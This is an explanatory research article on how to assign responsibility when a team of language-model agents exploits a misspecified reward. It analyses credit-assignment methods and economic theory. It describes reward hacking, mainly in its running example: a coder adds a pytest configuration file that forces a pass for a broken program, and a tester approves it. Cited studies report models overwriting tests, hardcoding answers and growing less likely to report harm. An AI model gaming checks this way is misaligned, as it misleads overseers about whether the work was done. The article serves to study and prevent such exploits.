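# Assigning responsibility when a group of AI agents exploits a misspecified reward

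## What is a reward exploit by a group, and what does responsibility for it mean?

A reward exploit is behaviour that earns an AI system a high score without achieving what its designers wanted the score to measure. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program (the agent) tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) and shifts towards actions that earned more of it. The person who writes the rule for calculating the reward can rarely put everything they want into a formula, so the rule measures a close substitute that a computer can check. This score is the proxy reward, and what the designers wanted is the intended objective. Most researchers call an exploit "reward hacking"; some call it "specification gaming".

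Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention a boat in a racing game that went round in circles picking up bonus items instead of following the track. They also gave the first formal definition of the problem, and their example of a cleaning robot makes it easy to follow. The robot's owner wants the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen cleaned and values each room at 1, but pays the robot only for the attic. A robot that cleans just the attic collects a proxy reward of 1 and does work worth 1. A robot that skips the attic and cleans the other two rooms collects 0 and does work worth 2. The proxy ranks the two robots one way and the owner ranks them the other way. In general, Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if there are two policies (rules of behaviour) π and π′ for which

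J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′),

where J is the total reward that a policy can expect. Hardly any proxy escapes this. They prove that if policies may act at random, such a reversal always exists unless the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant.

That is a fact about the reward, though, and not about any particular episode. To find out whether a system collected more than it earned on one occasion, one needs the gap:

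gap = proxy reward − value achieved on the intended objective.

If both terms run from 0 to 1, a gap of 1 means that the agents received the maximum reward when the true reward was 0. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the same difference for single actions and notes that in practice nobody has direct access to the true reward.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts a policy optimised for the proxy as reward hacking only if it does worse on the true reward than a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving used for comparison. Suppose a system collects full marks on a task it has not solved, and the base policy never solves it either. The gap is 1, so this is an exploit by the first definition, but not by the second, because the system did no worse than the base policy. The gap seems more useful for assigning responsibility, since the complaint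 is usually about one episode in which a group collected a reward it had not earned.

### A planner, a coder and a tester

Suppose three agents write software together, each built on a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots). The planner reads the task and breaks it into steps. The coder writes the program. The tester reviews the coder's files and approves or rejects them. Approved files then go through automatic tests. All three agents receive a reward of 1 if the test result is a pass, and 0 if it is a fail or the tester rejects the files. A single reward shared by a whole group is called a team reward.

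On one task, the coder submits a program that does not work, along with an extra configuration file that makes the testing tool report a pass whatever the program does. The tester approves the files, the tool reports a pass, and each agent receives a reward of 1. Since the program is useless, the intended value is 0 and the gap is 1.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) describe coding systems with this division of labour in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, and the configuration file is one of three tricks they study. It works on pytest, a common tool for testing Python programs, because pytest loads files that come with the submission. In their experiments, the model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B came to rely mainly on this trick after reinforcement learning. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists cruder methods from earlier research, in which models overwrote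 the tests, deleted the lines that check a result, or ended the program early.

### An exploit looks like a success

An ordinary failure is easy to notice because the tests fail and the reward is 0. An engineer then starts looking for the mistake, but the search is hard. *BLADE* (2026) observes that neither a failed outcome nor a list of wrong steps necessarily shows which mistake was responsible. After an exploit, the planner, coder and tester have a perfect score, so nobody has a reason to ask which of them is responsible until a stricter check shows that the program does not do its job.

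*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with two sets of tests. The agents could see the first set, which tested each feature of the program separately. The second set was hidden and tested the same features in combination, as a real user would use them. Every frontier agent scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, and the largest gap in the study was 100 points, on tasks of more than 25,000 lines. One "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. These agents did not work in teams of planners and testers, but a team reward that depends on visible tests would miss the same kind of failure.

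In the running example, a suitable check is easy to build. Hu and colleagues load the program in an isolated process, call the relevant function on the same test inputs and compare each answer with the expected one. This check never starts pytest, so the configuration file has no effect. A stricter check can also be wrong, and Hu and colleagues warn that theirs may fail a program for reasons unrelated to cheating.

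There is a further difficulty, which the possible outcomes of one episode bring out.

| What happened | Proxy reward | Intended value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program works and passes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The program is broken and the tests catch it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The program is broken and the added file produces a pass | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The program is broken by a bug that the tests happen to miss | 1 | 0 | 1 |

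The added file and the missed bug give identical numbers, and researchers disagree on whether to count them as the same thing. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole difference between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, including when a program's features work separately but break when combined. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) is more careful, and notes that such a figure measures test outcomes, whereas tampering can be observed directly.

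In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic puzzle in which a model can either find the right expression or edit the files that define and check the puzzle. A model can get a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 there only by editing a file, so the two scores are enough to identify an exploit. On ordinary programming problems, the scores are not enough, because plain mistakes also produce programs that pass visible tests and fail hidden ones. For those problems, Khalifa and colleagues had a second model read each solution and flag copied test values and fixed answers. Its labels agreed moderately to well with human labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).

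The narrower reading is surely the right one for questions of responsibility. A coder that makes an honest slip needs a different remedy from one that rigs the test report, and calling both exploiters discards information an investigator wants. Accordingly, Hu and colleagues require both a failed strict check and evidence of a known trick before they count an exploit as confirmed.

### Four questions inside "who is responsible?"

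Asking who is responsible for a confirmed exploit combines four questions: whose action caused it, how much each agent contributed to it, which agent to change so that it does not recur, and who deserves blame or must answer for it.

Lawyers and philosophers have long drawn similar distinctions. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating causal responsibility, role responsibility (the tasks and duties that come with a position), legal liability and moral responsibility. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm and human-AI military teams, cites a similar list from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which frames role responsibility as the question of whose duty it was to do something. These lists do not match the four questions one for one.

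On causation, Porter and colleagues ask only whether someone was a cause, not whether they were the main one. They suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The coder's file meets this test, and so does the tester's approval, because without it the files would never have reached the automatic tests. The planner was probably not a cause, because the file produces a pass whatever the program does, so the content of the plan made no difference. To be sure, one would have to know whether the coder would have submitted anything without a plan.

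The answer so far identifies the coder and the tester as causes but does not measure how much each contributed. Porter and colleagues use a yes-or-no notion of cause to avoid arguing over which cause matters most. A designer who wants to train the agents has to address that question, because training needs a number for each agent. Here either agent could have prevented the whole reward by acting differently, so it is not obvious how to divide a reward of 1 between them, and the designer needs a separate rule for measuring contribution.

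Which agent to change is a practical question, and the literature on diagnosing failed teams gives two answers that conflict in this case. *DCFA* (2026) aims to find the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure, on the ground that this is the most useful point for a repair. Here, that mistake is the coder's file. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, also want to guide repairs, but they take account of roles. If a later agent had the job of catching an error and missed it, they assign the failure to that agent, here the tester, because the team could still have recovered until then.

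Both answers have merit. Retraining the coder removes the habit from only that coder, while a better tester would also catch the trick in the coder's replacement. But a stricter tester may also reject genuine solutions, as Hu and colleagues found with agents assigned to verify code. The easiest fix may not require changing either agent. Khalifa and colleagues recommend separating the files a model can write from the files that check its work. With that separation, the coder's trick fails even if both agents behave as before.

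Porter and colleagues hold that none of the three agents can bear blame. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems are not moral agents either, because such systems cannot choose to act differently. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion for other reasons, such as that AI systems lack consciousness or understanding. On this view, an AI agent can have tasks but no duties. The coder caused the exploit and the tester failed at its task, but a person or institution must answer for the result. This could be the company that trained the coder, the engineer who put the team together, or whoever wrote the reward, whose share of the blame is a separate question.

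Even for people, moral responsibility requires more than causation. Porter and colleagues hold a person morally responsible for an outcome only if that person was a cause of it, could have chosen not to be, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. They also report that an NHS England document on patient safety advises investigators not to use the word "cause" at all, because people so readily confuse cause with blame.

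In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) points out that courts distinguish deliberate acts from accidents and negligence. He argues that intention can be studied in AI agents too, in the thin sense of acting towards a goal, without deciding whether they are conscious. In the example, this would separate a coder that adds the file to get the pass from one that adds it as routine set-up. If Porter and colleagues are right, neither coder is to blame, but the difference still matters for how to repair the coder, and perhaps for what its makers ought to have foreseen.

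### How the agents came to be a group

How well an investigator can answer any of these questions depends on where the team came from. Some developers train the agents together on one reward. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, work with language-model teams of this kind and note that a shared final reward obscures individual contributions and can encourage free-riding. The developer of such a team at least controls the training and can record it. Park, in *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a student project at Stanford University, trained three agents on a team reward from a weaker model that read their conversation and code. Park also logged the results of the real tests without using them in training, so the gap between the reward and the test results could be measured.

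Other teams consist of models that different companies trained separately. Hu and colleagues give the example of an automated pipeline in which an open-weight coding agent (one whose parameters anyone can download) proposes a patch that rigs the tests, and a frontier model from another developer later reviews it. The agents' training may have finished long before they began working together, and the "reward" may be only a grade on their joint work. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for exploits that a model learns in training and "specification gaming" for what it does in deployment, while granting that the behaviour in deployment may often originate in training.

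That origin can be in a model's earlier training. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned small models on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which roughly 1.2% happened to contain cheating. After further reinforcement learning on the puzzle, one of the models, which had not learned to cheat under reinforcement learning alone, cheated in over 96% of its attempts in the final evaluation. If such a model later served as the coder in someone else's team, the team's records would show the coder adding the file but not the examples from which it had learned to cheat, and the engineer who put the team together might be unable to obtain them.

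## Why does a shared reward hide who did what?

A team reward is one number, and training applies it to everything that every member of the team did. The training program first turns the reward into an advantage, which measures how much better an attempt went than a baseline. For language models, the baseline is often the average reward over several attempts at the same task. Training then makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The update to agent i is proportional to

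A × ∇ log π_i(action_i),

where A is the advantage and the second factor is the direction in which the agent's parameters must move to make its action more likely. With a team reward, A is the same for every agent.

Suppose the planner, coder and tester attempt one task four times. Three attempts are honest and fail, so each earns a reward of 0. In the fourth, the coder adds its configuration file, the tester approves it and the reward is 1. Subtracting the average reward of 0.25 gives the fourth attempt an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others −0.25. Training then makes the coder more likely to add the file and the tester more likely to approve it. It also makes the planner more likely to write whatever plan it wrote in that attempt. If the planner's best plan came from one of the honest attempts, training makes that plan less likely.

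Over thousands of attempts, much of this error cancels. A phrase in the plan that has no effect on the tests appears in both successful and failed attempts, so training raises and lowers its probability by roughly equal amounts. A team reward is therefore a noisy guide to what each agent contributes to the proxy reward, and it gets noisier as the team grows. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, uses the term "credit diffusion" for what happens when every member receives the same credit. But averaging helps only the person training the team. An investigator looking at a single episode has one reward for three agents, and that reward is compatible with any division of responsibility among them.

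Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams this way in *Avalon-M1*. A "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. Training applies one collective advantage to every token (word fragment) that any agent writes, without estimating who contributed what. Each reward is attached to a particular tool call, so a designer could look up which agent collected it, but Zarov and colleagues add all the rewards together. Even looking them up would not reliably show who was responsible for an exploit, because the agent that starts the test run may not be the one that rigged it.

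All nine agents also run on the same parameters and differ only in their role descriptions and what they have read. If a coder in such a team finds an exploit, training changes the parameters that the planner and tester also use. It therefore makes little sense to ask which agent learned the exploit, though one can still ask which role carried it out.

### Two kinds of free-rider

Researchers usually use "free-rider" to mean an agent that does little of the work but receives the same reward as everyone else. An exploit can create a different kind of free-rider. We can call the first kind an idle agent and the second a bystander, which takes no part in the exploit but is rewarded for it. The two are easy to confuse because they receive the same reward, but an agent can be one without being the other. If a planner writes a careful plan and the coder ignores it and rigs the tests instead, the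 planner is a bystander even though it worked hard. A tester that approves every file without opening it is idle, but it isn't a bystander, because its failure to check the files let the exploit through.

Whether a bystander is to blame depends on what it knew. If the planner never saw the configuration file, it could not have known that its reward was unearned. Under the conditions that Porter and colleagues set for blaming a person, the lack of foreseeability alone would rule out blame. If the planner instead read the coder's messages, understood what the file did and carried on, it still did nothing to produce the exploit, but it could have warned someone. The difference matters for repairs because retraining may be useful for an agent that had the information but is pointless for one that lacked it.

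One could tell these cases apart in the experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could write code to satisfy the faulty test, which its instructions forbade, submit correct code that failed it, or report the fault. In the team versions, each agent could also open a file showing the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. An honest agent that opened this file, saw a teammate's cheating and reported nothing is in a different position from an honest agent that never opened it, but the two would look the same from their submissions alone.

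Some evidence suggests that training on a team reward produces agents that refuse to do harm but do not report it. Zarov and colleagues tested their agents over the course of training in three staged situations that called for human oversight. The agents almost always refused to do harm themselves. None took control from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99% of those in the role of engineer refused to sign a doctored safety report. However, in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, they became less likely to tell a human what was happening. In the whistleblowing scenario, reporting dipped and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting fell because nothing in training rewarded reporting to outsiders, though they say their experiments do not isolate the cause. The scenarios also concern serious harm rather than rigged tests, so they are only indirect evidence about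 exploits.

If the planner reports the configuration file and the engineer cancels the team reward, the planner's reward falls from 1 to 0, whereas it keeps the 1 if it stays silent. Unless the designer rewards reports separately, an agent that learns from the team reward has a reason to stay silent about any exploit that nobody else is likely to catch.

### Holmstrom's theorem

Economists studied the idle agent long before teams of language models existed. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied people who produce something together when nobody can observe how hard each one works. He showed that if the members divide all of their output among themselves, no division will get them all to work as hard as they should. Border (2004), in lecture notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the argument and fills gaps in the original proof.

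There are n agents, with n greater than 1. Agent i chooses an effort a_i, which costs it v_i(a_i), and the efforts together produce an output x. Since only x is observable, agent i's pay can depend only on x. Write it as s_i(x). The shares must add up to the output:

s_1(x) + s_2(x) + … + s_n(x) = x.

Effort is efficient when it makes output minus total cost as large as possible. This requires each agent to work until a little more effort would add as much to its cost as to output:

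marginal cost of effort = marginal output.

An agent looking after its own interests makes a different comparison, because it receives only part of what it adds. It stops when

marginal cost of effort = marginal share × marginal output,

where the marginal share is the part of one extra unit of output that goes to the agent. For both equations to hold, each agent's marginal share must be 1. But if the shares always add up to x, then the marginal shares always add up to 1, and n numbers that are each equal to 1 add up to n. With two or more agents this is a contradiction.

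A simple example shows how much surplus is lost when agents share output equally. Let three agents produce x = a_1 + a_2 + a_3, where agent i's effort a_i has a disutility of a_i²/2. Marginal disutility is a_i and marginal output is 1, so the efficient effort is 1 each. At that level the team produces 3 with a total disutility of 1.5, leaving a surplus of 1.5. If each agent receives a third of the output, its marginal share is 1/3, so it chooses an effort of 1/3. The team then produces 1, and the surplus falls to 5/6. An agent that worked at the efficient level while the others stayed at 1/3 would receive 5/9 and incur a disutility of 1/2, for a net payoff of 1/18, compared with 5/18 if it had also stayed at 1/3.

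Border points out that this derivation covers only pay rules that vary smoothly with output. His fuller proof shows that rules with sudden jumps do no better. Suppose output comes in slightly below the efficient level. Nobody knows who slacked, so everyone's pay has to fall, and by enough to make slacking not worthwhile for each agent. Near the efficient point, the effort an agent saves by slacking is worth about as much as the output the team loses, so the total punishment for n agents must be about n times the lost output. But if the shares must add up to the total output, total pay can fall only by the amount of the lost output.

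The problem can be avoided if the agents' shares don't have to add up to the total output. Border's example is a bonus that every agent receives if output reaches the efficient level and nobody receives otherwise. In the case above, one could pay each agent 0.9 if the output is at least 3. If the others are working, an agent that works at the efficient level keeps 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and one that slacks gets nothing, so none of them wants to slack. But if nobody else works, doing nothing is the best choice, so the rule can also leave the whole team idle. The bonuses come to 2.7 and the output to 3, so someone outside the team has to take the remaining 0.3. Holmstrom saw this as a new role for an owner or employer, and a reason why a firm with an outside owner might do better than a partnership. Rasmusen (1987) showed that the theorem need not hold when the agents are averse to risk.

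### Does the theorem apply to AI agents?

In the running example, the planner, coder and tester each receive the full reward of 1 for a pass, so a single pass produces a total reward of 3. An employer could not do this for long with money, but a training reward is just a number and can be copied to every agent. Each agent's marginal share is 1, as efficiency requires.

| Pay to each of the three agents | Total paid | Effort of each | Output | Surplus |
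|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the output | x | 1/3 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 0.9 if output reaches 3, otherwise 0 | 2.7 | 1 | 3 | 3/2 |
| The full output | 3x | 1 | 3 | 3/2 |

(The middle row assumes that the agents expect one another to work.) Even splitting the reward into thirds would not automatically recreate Holmstrom's problem. His workers slack because they dislike effort, whereas a language model in training loses no reward for a longer plan or a more careful review unless the designer subtracts some, for example with a penalty on each token. Without such a penalty, a third of the reward is still better than none, so the agent's best course stays the same. Holmstrom's result therefore does not prove that agents with a team reward must free-ride. When an agent that receives the full team score does little, either effort reduces its reward or something went wrong in the learning.

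An agent that receives the full team score but is penalized for its own tokens will work only as far as its work raises the score. This matters particularly after an exploit. Once the coder adds its file, nothing the planner writes can raise the proxy reward, although a working program may still need a good plan. Any penalty on length would then train the planner to write less and less. The coder's exploit could therefore make a previously hard-working planner idle, and an investigator who arrived later might mistake that idleness for the original fault.

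One part of Holmstrom's argument does carry over, which is that nobody can tell from the total alone who was responsible for it. Without other evidence, an engineer who discovers the gap and takes back the reward has to take it from all three agents. Developers of AI teams can usually get that evidence by recording what each agent did, whereas Holmstrom assumed that nobody could see it.

### Lazy agents

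In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found idle agents in a team where neither a split reward nor a penalty for effort seems able to explain them. They examined ReMA, an existing method that trains two agents to solve mathematics problems by taking turns. A "meta-thinking" agent plans and monitors, and a "reasoning" agent does the calculations. Both use the same parameters but have different instructions. The only reward is for the final answer, and training applies it equally to every turn.

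After training, the reasoning agent often left its turn blank or merely summarised what the other agent had written. To measure each agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model from attending to one agent's step and recorded how much the model's predictions for the next step changed. Before training, both agents had considerable influence. During training with ReMA, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell towards zero, while the other agent came to dominate. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the pair scored 75.0% before training and 74.4% after. Adding an instruction not to give trivial responses raised the score to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

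Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training formula. ReMA divides the update from each attempt by its number of turns, T, so that long conversations do not count for more than short ones. If two attempts start identically and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/6 in the long one. At the point where they diverge, training pushes three times as hard towards the short attempt, unless the rest of its update is much smaller. Attempts in which one agent does nothing tend to be short, especially early in training, so the formula ends up favouring them.

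The explanation seems right for successful attempts. Zhang and colleagues say that the same bias holds for failures, because training penalises shorter failures less, but this does not appear to follow from their theorem. Dividing by a smaller number makes a penalty larger as well as a reward, so the formula would favour short attempts only when they succeed. How strongly it encourages idleness would then depend on how often the team succeeds.

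The proposed remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division by T. It also gives each step a bonus for its influence on the next one, averaged over similar steps in other attempts. This bonus is related to the counterfactual methods in the next section. Dr. MAMR also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards it when doing so makes a correct answer more likely. The average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks were as follows.

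| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, trained | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| Two agents, not trained | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| Two agents, trained with ReMA | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| Two agents, trained with Dr. MAMR | 58.43 | 62.49 |

On average, a pair trained with ReMA did worse than one agent working alone, while a pair trained with Dr. MAMR, the repaired version, did better. ReMA's training also broke down on the smaller model, where the reward dropped to zero after 150 steps, while Dr. MAMR stayed stable. When Zhang and colleagues put the division by T back into Dr. MAMR, the smaller model's score on OlympiadBench, one of the harder benchmarks, fell from 52.3 to 47.9. When they removed the influence bonus instead, it fell to 45.3. The division by T is therefore probably only part of the cause, though these figures measure accuracy, not idleness.

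The influence bonus would be less helpful against an exploit. It rewards an agent for affecting what happens next, and a coder that persuades the tester to approve a rigged file has a lot of influence. A designer who used the bonus to prevent idleness could give more reward to the agent behind the exploit.

A team reward does not always lead to idleness. Zarov and colleagues gave every token the same advantage, and their teams' average score on 16 benchmarks still rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during reinforcement learning. The share of episodes in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Zarov and colleagues also cite earlier research in which agents trained only on a team reward matched methods designed for credit assignment. They report that the developers of Kimi K2.5 were more cautious, training only the agent that directs the others and freezing the rest, because they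 considered credit too ambiguous and training too unstable. The Avalon results show that a team can improve without individual credit, but one or two of the nine agents may still have been idle, since an average team score would not reveal it. Park's experiment with a weak monitor tested directly for free-riders.

### Hidden gifts

Idle agents receive credit for work they did not do. An agent can also do something essential that training fails to connect with the reward. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a small game to study this. Two agents move around a grid, each with its own locked door. An agent that opens its door receives 0.5, and if both agents open their doors, each receives a further 1.0. There is only one key, so whichever agent uses it first must then drop it for the other.

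An agent sees only the nine squares around it. When it finds the key, it cannot tell whether the other agent dropped it there or nobody has touched it yet. Malenfant and Richards call the dropped key a "hidden gift". Keeping the key earns nothing extra, so the agents have no conflict of interest.

After training with any of the nine learning algorithms tested, several of them designed for assigning credit in teams, agents opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. With four of the algorithms, the agents sometimes dropped the key early in training but learned never to drop it. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they were holding the key did not help.

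Telling each agent its own last action did help. The agents had some memory, so they could then connect the shared reward with having dropped the key earlier. With this information, agents trained by a plain policy-gradient method (the simple update at the start of this section, with a learned baseline) succeeded far more often than random ones, though their results varied a lot from run to run. The more elaborate algorithms that Malenfant and Richards retested still failed, including COMA, which bases its estimate of each agent's contribution on what would have happened had that agent acted differently. In the final version of the paper, Malenfant and Richards also derive a correction to the update that makes success more reliable, but the designer must know in advance which part of the reward is individual and which is collective.

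The coder's configuration file works the same way, except that it is a gift only as measured by the proxy reward. The planner receives a reward because of something it did not see, and training credits whatever the planner was doing at the time. The experiment suggests that even the agent that performed the decisive act may not learn that the act led to the reward without a record of its own actions. An investigator is better placed, since a log of the game would show exactly who dropped the key and when. But the log can include acts that other agents could not see, so whether a bystander knew about an act has to be judged by the information that reached that agent, not by the full log.

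It is unclear how far the result extends to teams of language models. The game is tiny, the agents' memory is limited, and Malenfant and Richards do not fully explain why some of the algorithms kept failing. They also note that agents able to talk could agree beforehand to leave the key for each other. A coder could likewise tell the planner about its file, and a planner that had read the message could no longer count as an unknowing bystander.

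## How is one agent's share of an exploit calculated?

Researchers measure one agent's contribution by comparing the team's result with the result the team would have had if that agent had behaved differently. The three main formulas for this are leave-one-out credit, COMA's counterfactual baseline and the Shapley value. Researchers mostly use them to divide a reward, but they can also use them to divide the gap, in which case a large share counts against an agent rather than in its favour.

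The running example needs more numbers, because each formula depends on what would have happened without the exploit. Suppose an honest team solves the task 40% of the time, and an honest program passes the tests exactly when it works. Suppose a tester doing its job spots the configuration file and sends the coder back to write an honest program. (In the earlier version, a rejection ended the episode with a reward of 0.) For simplicity, suppose all planners are equally good. The expected results are then as follows.

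| Coder | Tester | Proxy reward | Intended value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the file | Approves it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adds the file | Sends it back | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Writes an honest program | Does either | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The exploit therefore needs both the coder and the tester.

### Leave-one-out credit

The simplest formula replaces one agent with a reference policy, which is some default behaviour, and subtracts the new result from the old one:

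D_i = v(team) − v(team with agent i replaced by the reference policy).

Here v can be any quantity one wants to divide, and the reference policy is, for now, an honest agent. If v is the proxy reward, the coder's credit is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, the tester's is also 0.6, and the planner's is 1 − 1 = 0. The planner was a bystander in this episode, and the formula removes the reward that a shared score would have given it.

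*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes a version of this idea that predates language models, developed by Wolpert and Tumer for agents that each choose which night of the week to go out. Each agent's reward is the difference between what happened and what would have happened with that agent fixed in a default state. Most of what the other agents did appears in both terms and cancels, so in a large group this reward is much less noisy than a shared one.

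Li and colleagues apply the formula to a pair of language models, a "Thinker" that writes out reasoning and a "Solver" that gives the final answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus the reward the Solver gets when it answers alone, so a Thinker whose reasoning doesn't change the reward gets 0. The formula can't calculate the Solver's credit, because without a Solver there is no final answer to grade. Li and colleagues instead give the Solver a mixture of the pair's reward and the reward for answering alone.

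An agent's calculated share depends on what stays fixed in the comparison. The original formula changes one agent's action and keeps the actions of all the others. That makes sense when everyone acts at the same moment, but language models usually take turns. If the coder's program changed but the tester's review stayed the same word for word, the review might discuss a file that no longer existed. Li and colleagues keep the other agent in place but let it write a new answer, which usually makes more sense for agents that take turns.

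On the gap, the coder's credit is 1 − 0 = 1, the tester's is 1 and the planner's is 0. The credits add up to 2, although the gap is only 1. There is no mistake here. If the coder had been honest the whole gap would have disappeared, and the same is true of the tester. Leave-one-out credit measures how much changing a single agent would have achieved, and when two agents are jointly necessary, either change achieves everything. But it does mean that the credits are not shares. (If either agent could have produced the exploit without the other, both would get 0, a problem for the later section on causes.)

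A team of n agents needs n results in addition to the actual one, so the computation required grows slowly with team size. Each result may be an average over several runs, since language models do not give the same output every time.

### COMA's counterfactual baseline

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, saw two drawbacks in leave-one-out credit. It needs an extra simulation for every agent, and somebody has to choose the default action, which can be difficult. Their method, COMA, avoids both. During training, a neural network called a critic learns to predict the reward that will follow if the agents take a particular combination of actions in a particular situation s. This prediction is Q. The credit (or advantage) for agent i's action is

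A_i = Q(s, u) − Σ π_i(u′) × Q(s, u with agent i's action changed to u′),

where u is the combination of actions that the agents took, π_i(u′) is the probability that agent i would have chosen u′, and the sum runs over all the actions open to it. The second term is therefore the average result over everything this agent might have done, with its teammates' actions unchanged. COMA has no need for a separate reference policy because it compares the agent with its own usual behaviour.

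Suppose the coder adds the file half the time and the tester approves whatever it receives. The coder's average proxy reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, so adding the file has an advantage of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Writing an honest program has an advantage of 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, so training on the proxy would discourage it. The average gap is 0.5, so the advantage of adding the file, measured on the gap, is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

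These numbers depend on how often the coder cheats. If it adds the file with probability p, the advantage of adding it is 0.6 × (1 − p) on the proxy and 1 − p on the gap.

| How often the coder adds the file | Advantage on the proxy | Advantage on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| 50% of the time | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 90% of the time | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |

A coder that always cheats gets no credit for cheating on either measure, because its action is what one would expect of it. The same goes for a tester that approves everything. This property is good for training. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the baseline can't bias the update, because it doesn't depend on the action the agent took, and an agent that always does the same thing has nothing left to learn from the comparison. But the property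 is a serious defect when assigning responsibility, because an agent gets less blame the more firmly its habit is established. An investigator who wanted to use COMA's formula after training would do better to average over the behaviour of an earlier or honest version of the coder.

Most of the computation in COMA goes into training the critic. If each of n agents has |U| possible actions, a network with one output for every combination needs |U|ⁿ outputs. Foerster and colleagues instead feed the other agents' actions into the network and have it output one value for each action of the agent being evaluated. With five agents and ten actions each, the network needs 10 outputs instead of 100,000, and computing each agent's advantage takes a single pass through it.

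Their agents were units in the video game StarCraft, with a short list of possible moves. A language model's action is a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to list. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea by sampling. Its method, C3, keeps everything before an agent's message fixed and draws several alternative messages from the same model. Later agents then continue from each alternative to the end, and C3 compares each alternative's average reward with the average for the others.

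Suppose the coder writes four drafts at that point and two of them include the file. Each rigged draft scores 1 on the proxy and the other three drafts average 0.6, so its credit is 0.4. The credit varies with the drafts sampled, but a rigged draft's average is 0.3, the same as under COMA. C3 avoids prediction errors from a critic because it doesn't use one, but it needs more runs. On a team of two agents, Chen and colleagues ran each alternative four times and compared the resulting ranking with one based on 16 separate runs. The rank correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two rankings that were both based on 16 runs. For a critic trained on the same data, the correlation was only 0.29.

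Chen and colleagues also prove that removing an agent measures something different from changing its message. Removal changes what every later agent reads, so the result includes the value of having that agent there at all, and extra runs will not remove this effect. A complaint about the coder's configuration file is surely about what would have happened if the coder had written something else, rather than if there had been no coder.

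### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of economics that deals with dividing the proceeds of joint work. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time, and record how much the result changes when each one joins. The change depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value is the average over every possible order. As *Compositional RL* (2026) explains, only the set of agents who came earlier matters and not their order, so one can group the orders and write

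φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of agents that excludes i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In an exploit, v(S) can stand for the result when the agents in S behave as they actually did and the rest follow the reference policy.

The planner, coder and tester can be added in six different orders. Adding the coder raises the gap from 0 to 1 if the tester is already there, and otherwise changes nothing. The tester comes before the coder in three of the six orders, so the coder's Shapley value is 0.5. The tester's is also 0.5 by the same argument, and the planner's is 0 because adding it never changes the gap. The three values add up to the full gap of 1.

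In general, the agents' shares add up to the difference between the actual team's score and the score of a team made up entirely of reference agents. On the proxy reward, that difference is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the coder and tester get 0.3 each.

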